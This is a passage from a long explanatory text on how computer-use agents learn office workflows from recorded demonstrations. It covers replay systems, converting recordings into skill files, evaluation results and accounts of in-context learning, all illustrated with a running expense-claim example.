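Newer replay systems, unlike simple macros, store what the target looks like and what surrounds it, then search the current screen for the target. They may use a language model to prepare the recording, but they don't need one to choose each click.

*GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the software company Salesforce. After one demonstration, a language model labels the steps and identifies parameters, such as a recipient's email address. For each click, GPA stores the target along with nearby text and icons. When it runs the procedure, it first looks for something that resembles the target and clicks if there is one clear match. In a table with ten identical checkboxes, it uses the nearby text and icons to identify the right one.

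It does this by considering many hypotheses about where the target is now. A hypothesis (x, y, sₓ, s_y) places the target at (x, y) and assumes that the layout has stretched by a factor of sₓ horizontally and s_y vertically. If a neighbour was a horizontal distance a and a vertical distance b from the target in the recording, the hypothesis predicts that it is now at

(x + sₓa, y + s_yb).

Suppose the label "Total" was 200 pixels to the left of Submit and 40 pixels above it, and the window is now 1.5 times as wide. If Submit is now at (900, 600), with vertical positions measured from the top of the screen, the label should be at (900 − 1.5 × 200, 600 − 40) = (600, 560). Finding it there supports the hypothesis that Submit is at (900, 600). GPA repeatedly discards hypotheses that predict the neighbours' positions badly and varies the rest, until most cluster around one point.

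GPA then calculates its confidence by multiplying a score for how well the neighbours fit the predictions by a score for how tightly the hypotheses agree. Two equally plausible Submit buttons would spread the hypotheses out, and a tight cluster where the neighbours are missing would fit badly, so either problem lowers the confidence. When the confidence is below a threshold, GPA waits a second and checks the screen again. After a limited number of attempts, it reports a failure. Because GPA checks the screen before each action, it can detect that a click had no effect when the next target doesn't appear. It can't check the last click (Submit, in an expense claim) this way because no target follows it.

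In a pilot with 16 desktop tasks, two of them reimbursement claims, GPA succeeded every time and took 34 seconds on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which received a written version of the same demonstration and chose each action itself, succeeded 89% of the time and took 329 seconds on average. The pilot was small, and GPA's own developers ran it. The tasks also suited replay, since GPA could complete them only if the recorded steps still worked with the new values filled in.

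*AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does more of its checking after the action. It turns a recording into a skill for OpenClaw, a platform for software agents. For each click, it saves a 96-by-96-pixel picture of the target and a larger picture of its surroundings. During replay, it looks for the small picture near the recorded position, then for the larger one anywhere on the monitor. If both searches fail, it can click at the same relative position as in the recording. After acting, it waits up to two seconds for the next step's target to appear, or reads back the text it has typed, and it can retry a failed click.

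The system completed all 50 runs of a test that repeated five everyday workflows ten times each on the Mac where the researchers had recorded them. It also completed all 36 runs of a second test, most of which used dark mode, a zoomed display or a different starting screen. The dark-mode result is less impressive than it looks because the small pictures, taken in light mode, never matched, and the system located 95% of its targets by position alone. This worked, much as it would for an old macro recorder, because dark mode changes the colours but doesn't move the buttons. The system could fail if a redesign also moved the Submit button.

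Other systems turn to a language model when replay fails. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) does this with records of an agent's own successful runs rather than a person's demonstrations. If EchoPath can't locate one target, a model may find it, and if the situation as a whole no longer fits the record, the model makes a new plan. The researchers reran 159 tasks at a lower screen resolution, and EchoPath completed 145 (91%) with a median of about 20,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process. A rival method, which gave the model the earlier run as guidance and let it choose every action, completed 92% but used about 586,000 tokens. So when the task is the same, replay can be about as reliable as having a model choose every action, and it uses far fewer tokens.

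This arrangement works only if the system detects that the situation has changed. In a separate test on stored screenshots, EchoPath's check of the starting screen accepted 11 of 50 unsuitable screens, even though the researchers had taken the unsuitable ones from a different application wherever possible.

### What replay gives up

These systems give good reason to use replay for an employee who files the same kind of taxi claim every week. They can find a moved button if enough of its surroundings have stayed the same or moved with it. They can perform a required detour without information about its purpose, and repeating an unnecessary one does little harm.

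The hotel claim is harder. GPA can type a new amount but can't calculate the number of nights. If the form uses a pop-up calendar, GPA can select only the recorded date, because reaching another date requires working out which month is showing and how many clicks away the right month is. AppAgent-Claw keeps the actions in a fixed order, and Song and colleagues advise against varying any text that affects which screen appears next, such as a search term. They present the system as a way to reuse familiar workflows on one machine, not as a replacement for a general agent.

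Salesforce's *From One Demo to Reliable Automation* calls GPA a research prototype and lists repair after interface changes among the company's plans. It says that GPA pauses instead of guessing when its confidence is low. But the pause protects only against a screen that doesn't match the recording, because GPA's confidence measures only whether it has found the recorded button. If the category list looks the same as before, GPA can find "taxi" with high confidence and file the hotel bill under it.

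Salesforce therefore proposes that a language-model agent choose the workflow and supply the values, while GPA does the clicking. This is sensible when a workflow already exists, but someone still has to record one for hotels.

An agent that follows the steps keeps the order of the demonstration but can choose its own actions. *UI-Mate* shows the agent the recorded steps of its current subtask and lets it decide where to click. *Instruction Agent* (2025) also guides an agent with a single expert demonstration. *Syll* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the previous, current and next demonstrated steps. After each action, the system compares the new screenshot with what the recording suggests should appear, then moves to the next step, waits for the screen to finish loading or tries to recover.

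Zhang and colleagues tested this on loading a saved farm in the game Stardew Valley. With the recording, the agent went through all three phases of the task and took no actions outside the demonstrated path. When it had only an instruction, it returned ten times to phases it had already visited and never loaded the farm. This was a single comparison on an easy task, but it illustrates how the recording helps the agent keep track of its progress, a benefit of following steps that has little to do with copying clicks.

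### Features that accompany the right action

Whichever way it imitates, an agent has to identify what made the demonstrated action right. The employee attached the taxi receipt, which was at the top of her downloads folder because she had just downloaded it. The recording fits both "attach the receipt for this claim" and "attach the newest file", but an agent that learned the second rule could attach a holiday photo two weeks later.

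Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine studied this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their main example is a neural network that learns to drive from recordings showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking very well, the network learns to brake when it is on and gives little weight to pedestrians. The network scores well on the recordings, but on the road the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, so the network cannot use it to decide when to start. It drives better when the dashboard is hidden, even though it then has less information.

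More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help here either. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a policy that could use different subsets of the available features, then chose among the subsets by running the policy in the environment or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

Wen, Lin and colleagues, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), showed a common form of the problem, in which a network that sees several past moments may learn to repeat the demonstrator's previous action. This can happen because people often keep doing what they were just doing. To counter this, they trained the network to discard surplus information about that action. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), argued that the problem arises because a learner's own actions change what it sees next, and is not really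 about causes. A feature that was a reliable guide in the recordings can therefore become unreliable once the learner is in control. They showed that, for a broad class of problems, practice in a simulator can correct this without more help from the demonstrator.

The networks in these experiments learned a task by adjusting their weights to fit demonstrations. A language-model agent can use its background knowledge to judge that "attach the newest file" is an implausible rule for expense claims, but that knowledge helps less with a firm's internal codes. If the employee chose the first cost centre on a list, and it was also her department's, the agent could follow de Haan and colleagues' remedy and ask her whether she chose it for its position or its department.

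## Turning a recording into a reusable procedure

An agent needs a description of the employee's steps to follow them instead of replaying her clicks, and no recorder produces one directly. The recording of her taxi claim consists of a video and a long log with lines such as "left button pressed at (886, 412)" and "key 8 released". Before the agent can use this recording for the hotel bill, the system has to work out which control each click hit, which actions belong together, which values will change next time and how to tell that each part has worked. In current systems, a language model does most of this once, soon after the recording ends, and saves the result as text.

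### What each click meant

The log needs tidying first. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that films the whole screen at 30 frames per second and logs every mouse and keyboard event with its time. The software then joins separate keystrokes into one typing action, applies any backspaces so that only the final text remains, and combines a press, a movement and a release into a single drag. If the employee typed 85 and corrected it to 84, the cleaned log has one action, "type 84". In one of the recordings that come with *Work2Skill*, tidying reduced 176 input events to 37 actions.

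Even after cleaning, the log records a click only as a position, such as (886, 412), without noting that the Submit button was there at the time. A model can identify what was clicked from the video. For each action, Zhang and colleagues take a full frame and a close-up, draw a translucent red X where the user clicked, and give both images to a model that reads text and images. The model writes an entry describing what is visible, what the user seems to intend, the action itself and what should happen next. In one of their examples, the action is "Click the search bar in the taskbar" and the expected result is that a search window will open.

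The expectation is useful because an agent can later compare it with the screen. The intention, however, is a guess. A model could write that the employee chose Dana because Dana came first in the list, and nothing in the recording would contradict it.

The other way is to get the control's name from the software. Many applications provide an accessibility tree, a nested list of their controls with each one's name, role and position, mainly so that screen readers can describe the interface to blind users. *Work2Skill* records this information where it exists. A click on the Submit button is also a click inside the form, the page and the browser window, so the recorder has to choose among these overlapping elements. On Linux, it gives priority to the active window, then to named controls that a user can operate, then to items deeper in the nesting and finally to smaller ones. It therefore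 picks the Submit button and adds an entry like "Left Click push button - Submit" to the action list.

Timing makes it harder to identify the control an employee used. When the employee picks "taxi" from the list of categories, the list closes, and the recorder may look up the control after it has vanished. The recorder can then use a nearby event, such as a change of selection, and at export it can fill in a missing name from an event up to three seconds away. *Work2Skill* calls these matches heuristic and gives no figure for how often they are right. Some applications provide no useful names, so the control can be identified only from the picture.

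### Subtasks, values and checks

The next step divides the thirty or so actions into subtasks. Fixed rules can do this. Xing and colleagues start a new group when the user moves to another part of the interface or switches from navigating to entering data, and they keep keystrokes that form one command in the same group. Other systems use a language model to divide the actions. The taxi claim divides naturally into four subtasks: starting the claim, filling in the form, attaching the receipt and submitting.

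Then the writer has to decide which values are parameters. The amount, the date and the receipt will change, so the skill must leave out the number 84 and record where the next number comes from. "Type the amount" is too vague, because a hotel invoice may list a room rate, a tax and a total, so the skill should say "Type the total on the receipt." *Work2Skill* tells its writing agent to replace one recording's names, dates and amounts, but keep the formulas, thresholds, units and selection rules that determine them. If the employee had converted a fare from euros, the skill should include the source of the exchange rate but not that day's rate.

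Under the same rules, the agent must leave out misclicks and idle scrolling unless they show how to recover from a problem. It also must not include a lasting change merely because the demonstrator made one. If the employee had messaged Dana about that particular taxi ride, the skill would omit the message, because filing a claim doesn't require it. However, the agent may mistake the required visit to the travel guidelines for idle scrolling and omit it if the request doesn't mention the visit and the employee doesn't explain it.

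Each subtask also needs a completion check, something visible that shows it has worked. For attaching the receipt, a reasonable check is a file name next to the Attach button. For changes that should last, the *Work2Skill* rules call for refreshing or revisiting the page when needed to tell a saved result from a temporary one.

The result goes into a text file. Under the convention that Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* sets out, the file opens with a name and a description of at most 200 characters, and the instructions follow. The agent uses the description to decide whether to load the rest, so a badly described skill may stay closed when the employee needs it. A skill for her claim could look like this:

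```
name: file-expense-claim
description: File one claim in the company expense portal.
  Use when someone wants to claim back a cost and has a receipt.

Inputs: the receipt file, the category, the approver

1. Start the claim
   Open the expense portal and start a new claim.
   Done when an empty claim form is on the screen.

2. Fill in the form
   Choose the category that fits the receipt.
   Copy the total and the date of the expense from the receipt.
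   Enter the approver. The recording shows Dana but not the
   reason for choosing her. If the request names nobody, ask.
   Done when the form and the receipt agree.

3. Attach the receipt
   Choose the file for this expense. It may not be the newest.
   Done when its name appears on the form.

4. Submit
   Check the total again, then press Submit once.
   The recording ends here. Look for a confirmation. If none
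   appears, report this and do not press Submit again.

Limits: The recording covers a taxi fare of 84 dollars. If the
form has other fields, fill them in from the receipt or ask.

Added by the employee: Claims above 500 dollars need a
manager's approval.
```

Several of these lines describe gaps in the recording. *Work2Skill* forbids its agent to invent a success condition, so step 4 doesn't say that a confirmation page will appear, because the employee never recorded one. Only the employee could have supplied the last line.

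### The recorders from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced Record & Replay on 18 June 2026, according to Times of AI. At launch, the feature worked only on Macs and was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The user approves a request to record, does the task and stops the recording. Codex, OpenAI's agent, then examines the recording and drafts a skill that covers when to use the procedure, which inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* describes this as an "inspectable, editable skill". To file the hotel bill, the employee would start a new conversation, ask for the skill by name and supply the new values.

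Codex may not use the portal the way she did. OpenAI says Codex can complete the task by operating the screen, controlling a browser or using installed plugins, which connect it directly to other software. If the expense portal had a plugin, Codex could enter the hotel claim without opening the form or the travel guidelines. *Work2Skill*, by contrast, requires its skills to make changes through the visible controls unless the task explicitly requires another way. OpenAI's approach is probably faster, and it works better if the form is redesigned, but it preserves less of the recorded procedure.

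OpenAI recommends the feature for workflows with stable steps and clear criteria for success. It also advises users to add decision points and other hidden preferences afterwards, which would include the 500-dollar rule. The employee might not have thought of the rule before recording a taxi fare, but she may well notice it is missing when she reads a draft that goes straight from the form to Submit.

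Anthropic's "Record a skill", which Android Authority reported on 21 July, runs in Cowork, the part of Anthropic's Mac app where Claude works as an agent. It records the screen, clicks, typing and voice for up to about ten minutes. Anthropic encourages users to talk while they work so that they can explain "why you skip a step or how you choose between two options". Claude then proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving or dismissing it. If the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill, so a later recording of the hotel claim could extend the taxi procedure instead of creating a separate one.

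Both companies warn users to keep secrets off the screen. Anthropic retains screenshots but not the video or audio, and the user can remove the screenshots by deleting the task. This protects her privacy, but the screenshots may not show whether Dana's name was already in the field or the user picked it.

In one user's account, Verses Over Variables' *How to create skills using screen recordings*, the best parts of the resulting document were the list of inputs and a checklist to go through before publishing, both of which came from the narration and never appeared on the screen. The writer also advises treating every specific value in the file as suspect and testing the skill on a case that wasn't recorded. Neither company's documentation explains how its model decides which values to generalise or reports how often the skills work, so the better evidence about the conversion comes from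 research systems.

### Writing with the recording at hand

Many of these systems select some frames from a recording, describe the action in each and summarise the descriptions, always in that order. This causes problems when the summary leaves a detail unclear and the selected frames don't show it. Giving the model the whole recording at once avoids this, but a long video can take up too much of its context window.

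*Work2Skill* treats the recording as a folder of evidence that the writing agent can search. The folder contains the written request, the list of actions, the key log, pictures matched to the actions and the full video. The agent must read the request first and look at pictures of the beginning, the critical moments and the end, but it can choose what else to open. Because it writes the procedure in the same session, it can return to the evidence when it finds a gap in its draft. For example, if the draft contains the line "enter the approver", the agent can check the seconds before the click for that step to see whether the field was empty.

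In one documented run, the task was to book a restaurant table for ten, look up three alternatives, save the best two as favourites and only then confirm the booking. The agent used its tools 30 times. It read the logs, looked at 22 pictures in two batches, sampled the two-and-a-half-minute video twice, wrote a draft, read it back and revised it. The finished skill warns that the date and party size may reset between searches, and it delays the final confirmation until the alternatives are done. It also restricts the alternatives to the "Scranton area", the location in the original request, even though the agent's rules required it to generalise such details.

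A program then checks that the file has the right form and that the agent has reread it. This check can't detect a wrong step, and nobody runs the skill before saving it. A mistake in the employee's skill would therefore go unnoticed until she read the file or the agent used it to file a claim.

The researchers tested which evidence mattered by withholding parts of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote skills for 64 office and everyday tasks and used each skill on the task it came from. It averaged 85.3 points out of 100 and completed 31 tasks in full when the skills were written from all the evidence, compared with 74.7 points and 15 tasks without a skill. Removing the matched pictures, the interface labels or the key log lowered the average by 5.0 to 10.6 points and the number of completed tasks by 9 to 14, depending on which was removed.

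Removing the pictures lowered the average the most, to 74.6, about the same as having no skill. This is surprising because the agent could still extract frames from the video, though it no longer had pictures already matched to the actions. Removing the key log reduced full completion the most, to 17 tasks. That result is harder to interpret because the researchers also removed the click marks and captions from the pictures, and either loss could be responsible. Removing the interface labels, which come from the accessibility tree, lowered the results by at least 5 points and nine tasks.

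Two further conditions each used only one kind of evidence, either a plain list of actions with the names of their controls or the raw video. The list led to better results than the video, though both did worse than the full folder. Matching clicks to controls is therefore worth doing, at least for GPT-5.5. The written request was available in every condition, so these figures don't measure how well an agent could write a skill from a recording alone.

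The evidence for letting the agent choose its own order is weaker. The researchers compared their short instructions with longer ones that prescribed the stages of the work. The short instructions led to 4.0 more points and four more completed tasks, though writing the procedure used 12.7% more tokens. But both versions let the agent look at the evidence again, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of doing so. Models also used this freedom differently. GPT-5.5 sampled the video about twice per task, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did so about once in every four tasks and relied on the logs and pictures.

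How much a skill helps also depends on the ability of the model that writes it. GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points from skills it wrote itself, but only 1.1 from skills that a much smaller Qwen model wrote from the same recordings.

### A workflow that moves with the screen

*Work2Skill* puts the whole skill into the agent's instructions, with a note that it is advisory and that the user's request takes precedence. *UI-Mate* instead shows the agent the part it needs at the moment. A model first annotates each recorded step with the state of the screen, the intention, the action and the visual cues that identify the target. The demonstration d then becomes an ordered list of N subtasks:

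d = (s₁, …, s_N), where each sₙ = (ℓₙ, vₙ, uₙ).

Here ℓₙ is the subtask's goal, vₙ is its completion criterion and uₙ is the list of action descriptions. For the third subtask of the taxi claim, ℓ₃ could be "attach the receipt" and v₃ "the file's name appears on the form". The list u₃ could begin with "click Attach, below the amount" and "choose the receipt in the downloads folder". The descriptions contain no screen coordinates, so the agent must find the targets on the current screen to execute them.

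A pointer, nₜ, holds the number of the active subtask at step t. Writing n for its current value, the agent sees

gₜ = (ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N, ℓₙ, vₙ, uₙ),

which is a checklist of all the goals followed by the details of the active subtask. The policy takes gₜ as an additional input:

(rₜ, aₜ) ∼ π(· | x, hₜ, oₜ, gₜ).

The agent also gets one new action, which declares the active subtask complete. It should take this action when the screenshot meets the criterion vₙ. The pointer then changes as follows:

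nₜ₊₁ = min(nₜ + 1, N) if the agent declares the subtask complete, and nₜ₊₁ = nₜ otherwise.

The minimum simply keeps the pointer from running past the last subtask.

This arrangement gives the agent much less to read on long tasks. In one example, the recording shows someone adding a feature to a simple computer game in 323 actions, divided into seven subtasks. At step 105 of its own attempt, the agent could see the seven goals, each marked as done, current or still to do, and the 72 action descriptions for the current subtask, but not the descriptions for the other six.

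When the demonstration and the screen disagree, the agent should follow the screen. *UI-Mate* states that "the observation retains veto power over the demonstration". If the portal opens with a pop-up about a new travel policy, the agent should deal with it even though no recorded step mentions one. If the receipt is already attached, it should move on. The formulas don't enforce this priority. They condition on both the screenshot and the workflow, so the model has to learn which one to trust. The *UI-Mate* team encouraged this by including mismatched demonstrations in the training data.

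One limitation of the formulas is that the pointer never moves back, and the agent itself judges whether a criterion holds. Suppose the agent declares the receipt attached and the portal then drops the file because it is too large. The goal is still on the checklist, marked as done, but the detailed steps for attaching a receipt are gone. An attentive agent could repair the claim using only what it sees on the screen.

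Second, the representation has no separate place for parameters, so recorded values can stay in the text. One goal in the game example includes a speed of "about 300". For the hotel claim, the workflow could contain "type 84" while the request gives 612 dollars, and the agent would have to realise that the request takes precedence. When an agent writes a skill with named inputs, it decides once which values can change. In *UI-Mate*, the agent has to decide this on every run, which takes more judgement but avoids the risk of having turned the wrong values into parameters.

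### Testing the format

All these systems add structure to the recorded actions, and each addition is another place where a model can make a mistake. Xing and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested which additions help. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the 85 Google Slides tasks mentioned earlier, 43 with vague descriptions and 42 with precise ones. For each task, they presented the same sequence of recorded actions in different formats.

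For example, making a title bold and setting its size to 36 points takes seven actions. The flat list numbers them. The grouped version sorts them under "Select title element", "Apply bold formatting" and "Set font size", and labels each group by type, such as data entry. The full version adds what must be true before and after each group, and marks 36 as a parameter. A fourth version keeps the flat list and labels each step by type. In the fifth condition, the model got no demonstration. The model tried every task three times in each condition, for 1,275 attempts in all, and passed a task if at least two attempts succeeded.

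| What the model received | Vague tasks passed, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 33 (76.7%) |
| Flat list | 37 (86.0%) |
| Flat list with type labels | 37 (86.0%) |
| Named groups | 39 (90.7%) |
| Named groups with conditions and parameters | 39 (90.7%) |

On the precise tasks, where demonstrations made no difference, the model passed 36 or 37 of the 42 in every condition.

With named groups, the model passed six vague tasks that it had failed without a demonstration, and it failed none that it had passed. If the demonstrations made no difference, each of those six changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. With the flat list, the model passed six tasks that it had failed without a demonstration but failed two that it had passed, which could easily be due to chance.

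The researchers conclude that developers should organise recordings into named groups, but their results for individual tasks support this less firmly than the percentages suggest. With either format, the model passed the same six tasks that it had failed without a demonstration. The formats differed only on two other tasks, making a title and subtitle consistent and making a slide look professional. The model passed both without a demonstration, failed both with the flat list and passed both with the groups. In the title task, the flat list mixed steps for the title with steps for the subtitle, and the model confused them. The groups therefore prevented harm in two tasks but helped with no additional ones. By the same calculation as before, two changes in the same direction would happen by chance half the time. Grouping is still a sensible choice because it takes little effort and did no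 harm here, but the experiment provides much stronger evidence that a grouped demonstration beats no demonstration than that it beats a flat list.

Conditions and parameter labels brought no measurable gain, but the model had little chance to use them in this experiment. Claude wrote its whole plan at once, and a program then carried it out through Google's programming interface. Claude saw no screens while the plan ran, so it could not use a condition to check whether a step had worked. An agent like *UI-Mate* can make that check because it gets a new screenshot after each turn. The researchers also tested the model on the same task that each demonstration showed, so the values rarely had to change. The exceptions were two precise tasks whose demonstrations contained colours or coordinates that didn't fit. Claude passed both tasks without a demonstration and failed every attempt with one,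 even in the format that marks parameters.

The experiment covered one model and one application, and it scored the vague tasks generously. Any matching size and weight for the title and subtitle counted as a success, even if they differed from the demonstration. The scores therefore measure whether Claude produced an acceptable slide, not whether it learned the demonstrator's preferences. A similar test of the employee's agent would accept any claim with a plausible approver, even if her company would have sent it to someone else.

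## Learning from the example or recognising a familiar task

In the slide-editing experiment, a demonstration helped Claude pass six vague tasks that it had otherwise failed. Claude may have learned something new from the recorded steps, or it may have used them to recognise which familiar kind of improvement the user had in mind. We can't tell which from the pass rates, because they would look the same in both cases.

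*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) named these possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the examples indicate which known task the user wants, and the model applies what it learned in training. In task learning, the model works out a new rule from the way the examples pair inputs with outputs. Someone who saw a pile of film reviews and, separately, the words "positive" and "negative" could recognise the task of judging sentiment without knowing which word belonged to which review. They could not learn a new rule for labelling reviews that way, because they would need to see which label went with each review.

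An agent that only recognises an expense claim in the employee's recording will do what most offices do, even where her company differs.

### Three accounts of the mechanism

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, described in-context learning as inference over tasks met in training. A training document usually keeps to one subject and format, such as a short biography, and a model that infers the format can predict the next word better. Examples in a prompt trigger the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In a version with separate, countable formats, which Xie and colleagues call concepts, the prediction is a weighted sum:

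P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt).

Suppose there are only two formats. One puts a nationality after "was" 90% of the time, and the other usually puts an occupation there and gives a nationality 10% of the time. If the nationality format starts with a probability of 0.2, its odds are 0.25 to 1. Each example that gives a nationality multiplies these odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so two examples raise them to 20.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.95. The model now predicts a nationality after "Marie Curie was", but it has only recognised the format from the examples, and the fact that she was Polish comes entirely from its training.

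Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a predictor makes the best possible prediction as the number of examples grows. One condition is that the task in the prompt is in the training mixture, so the proof doesn't cover new tasks. They also showed that longer examples reduce the error even when the candidate tasks are hard to tell apart, which is more encouraging for a single recording of thirty actions.

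A second account concerns copying. Most language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads look back over the earlier text and bring information forward from it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the taxi recording, written as text, contains "Approver Dana Category Taxi", and the agent has just reached "Approver" on a new form. An earlier head has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Dana" carries the mark "Approver" and "Taxi" carries the mark "Category". The induction head searches for a mark that matches the current word, finds "Dana" and makes "Dana" more likely to come next. In symbols, the rule is

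[A][B] … [A] → [B].

Because A and B can be anything, this circuit can copy a meaningless cost code that appears nowhere in the training data. It would also make "Taxi" more likely after "Category" in the hotel claim, and some other part of the network would have to prevent that mistake.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced this ability. They suggested that a looser version of these heads, which matches similar words as well as identical ones, also accounts for most in-context learning in large models, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

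According to a third account, the network runs a learning algorithm as it reads. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes how Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on prompts in which a hidden linear rule connected pairs of numbers. A prompt might pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, then ask for the partner of 5, and the next prompt would use another rule. The outputs closely matched those of standard methods such as gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps. The weights stayed fixed, so the estimate of the rule existed only in temporary values computed while reading. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) and related theoretical papers showed how an attention layer can carry out a gradient descent step.

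This is task learning, since the multiplier is new in every prompt. But the network had trained on many linear rules and only had to identify which one applied. Its training also consisted entirely of such problems, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained on ordinary text.

### Revisions since 2025

Researchers still use all three accounts. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists Bayesian inference and induction heads among the leading hypotheses, and *When Context Sticks* (2026) treats the Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts as complementary. The accounts can be complementary because Bayesian inference describes what the network computes, and attention heads could carry out that computation.

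The claim about induction heads has changed most. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact encoding of the task. Adding this encoding to a model's internal calculations can make it perform the task with no examples in the prompt. The researchers disabled each kind of head in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced performance far more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models.

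Some heads act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the strongest function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. Crosbie and Shutova found that removing the strongest induction heads significantly reduced performance, a result that *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites as support for Olsson and colleagues. The two findings seem to conflict, possibly because some of the heads Crosbie and Shutova removed also encoded the task. Yin and Steinhardt also used a different measure from Olsson and colleagues, counting correct answers rather than measuring how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. Copying may still matter during training, since many function-vector heads began as induction heads.

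Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found different attention heads for recognition and learning within the same models, of up to 34 billion parameters. Some heads steered the model towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and others towards the correct label. Induction heads overlapped mostly with the first group. Identifying the possible labels is a narrower task than recognising an office procedure, but the result suggests that a model can do both recognition and learning on one prompt. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete as a model trains, so the balance between them may depend on training.

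### Wrong labels and reversed labels

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six language models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 labelled examples, then replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, though random labels should have ruined performance if the models had learned the task from the pairs. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. When the models had to produce the label, replacing the set of labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

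However, a test with random labels can't rule out that a model learns from examples. Random labels follow no rule, so even a model that does learn from examples could reasonably fall back on its training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead reversed every label, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%.

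When the labels in the examples were reversed, small models barely changed their answers, but the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It therefore followed the reversed rule more than three quarters of the time, which recognition alone can't explain. The larger models also did nearly as well when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, although only the examples showed what these words stood for. The original GPT-3, one of the models that Min and colleagues had tested, fell only to about chance when the labels were reversed.

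Google's Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models further trained to follow instructions, learned the labels "foo" and "bar" better than the original PaLM models but followed reversed labels less. Such training doesn't always prevent a model from following reversed labels, since text-davinci-002 was also trained this way and did follow them.

Later experiments on small models gave mixed results. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eight examples with reversed labels. Its accuracy on two sets of film reviews fell from just over 90% to 47% and 48%, so it neither kept the ordinary meaning of the labels nor adopted the new one. Wei and colleagues had used 16 examples of each label, and this model might have done better with as many. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with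 little more than a billion parameters learned reversed labels on tasks that required understanding a passage in the prompt, so size is not the only thing that matters. A new rule is still harder to learn when it contradicts old knowledge. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Llama and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones.

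Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the random-label result but found an exception. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters read eight descriptions of animals, each labelled "cat" or "dog". With a balanced mix of labels, they identified 51% to 86% of new dogs. When all eight labels were "cat", they identified at most 12%. In one model, a single "dog" label among the eight examples raised accuracy from 0% to 42%.

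Liu then drew the labels from five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models assigned these words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as the complete list of answers, and that this contradicts the Bayesian account. The contradiction is doubtful, because a Bayesian learner that had seen eight nonsense answers in a row would also expect the ninth to be nonsense.

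The practical warning is sounder. One taxi recording shows one category and one approver, the most uniform set of examples possible. The employee's agent is partly protected because her request mentions a hotel and the on-screen menu lists other categories. Liu's main tests used models without instruction training, and the usual chat format considerably reduced the effect in one instruction-trained model.

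### From labels to long sequences of actions

Choosing one label is much easier than working through a form. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested models on long sequences of actions in six tasks: chess, tic-tac-toe, crosswords, the Atari game Phoenix, finding a target on a grid and making a simulated cheetah run. An expert program supplied the demonstrations, each of which was a complete episode. The prompts contained between 0 and 512 demonstrations, ran to as many as a million tokens and did not explain the tasks. The models then played 100 episodes of up to 100 steps each, from starting positions that weren't in the demonstrations.

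The team varied the number of demonstrations for seven models from Google and OpenAI, all from 2024.

| Task | Effect of demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | One helped most models slightly, and more added nothing. No model beat random play. |
| Chess | More had little effect. The models nearly always lost to a very weak opponent. |
| Crosswords | More had little effect on most models and made two worse. |
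| Tic-tac-toe | OpenAI's o1 models showed signs of learning and reached expert level. Most others barely beat random play. |
| Grid | Google's Gemini models improved steadily when they received positions as coordinates. Most models got worse with more demonstrations when they received the grid as a text drawing. |
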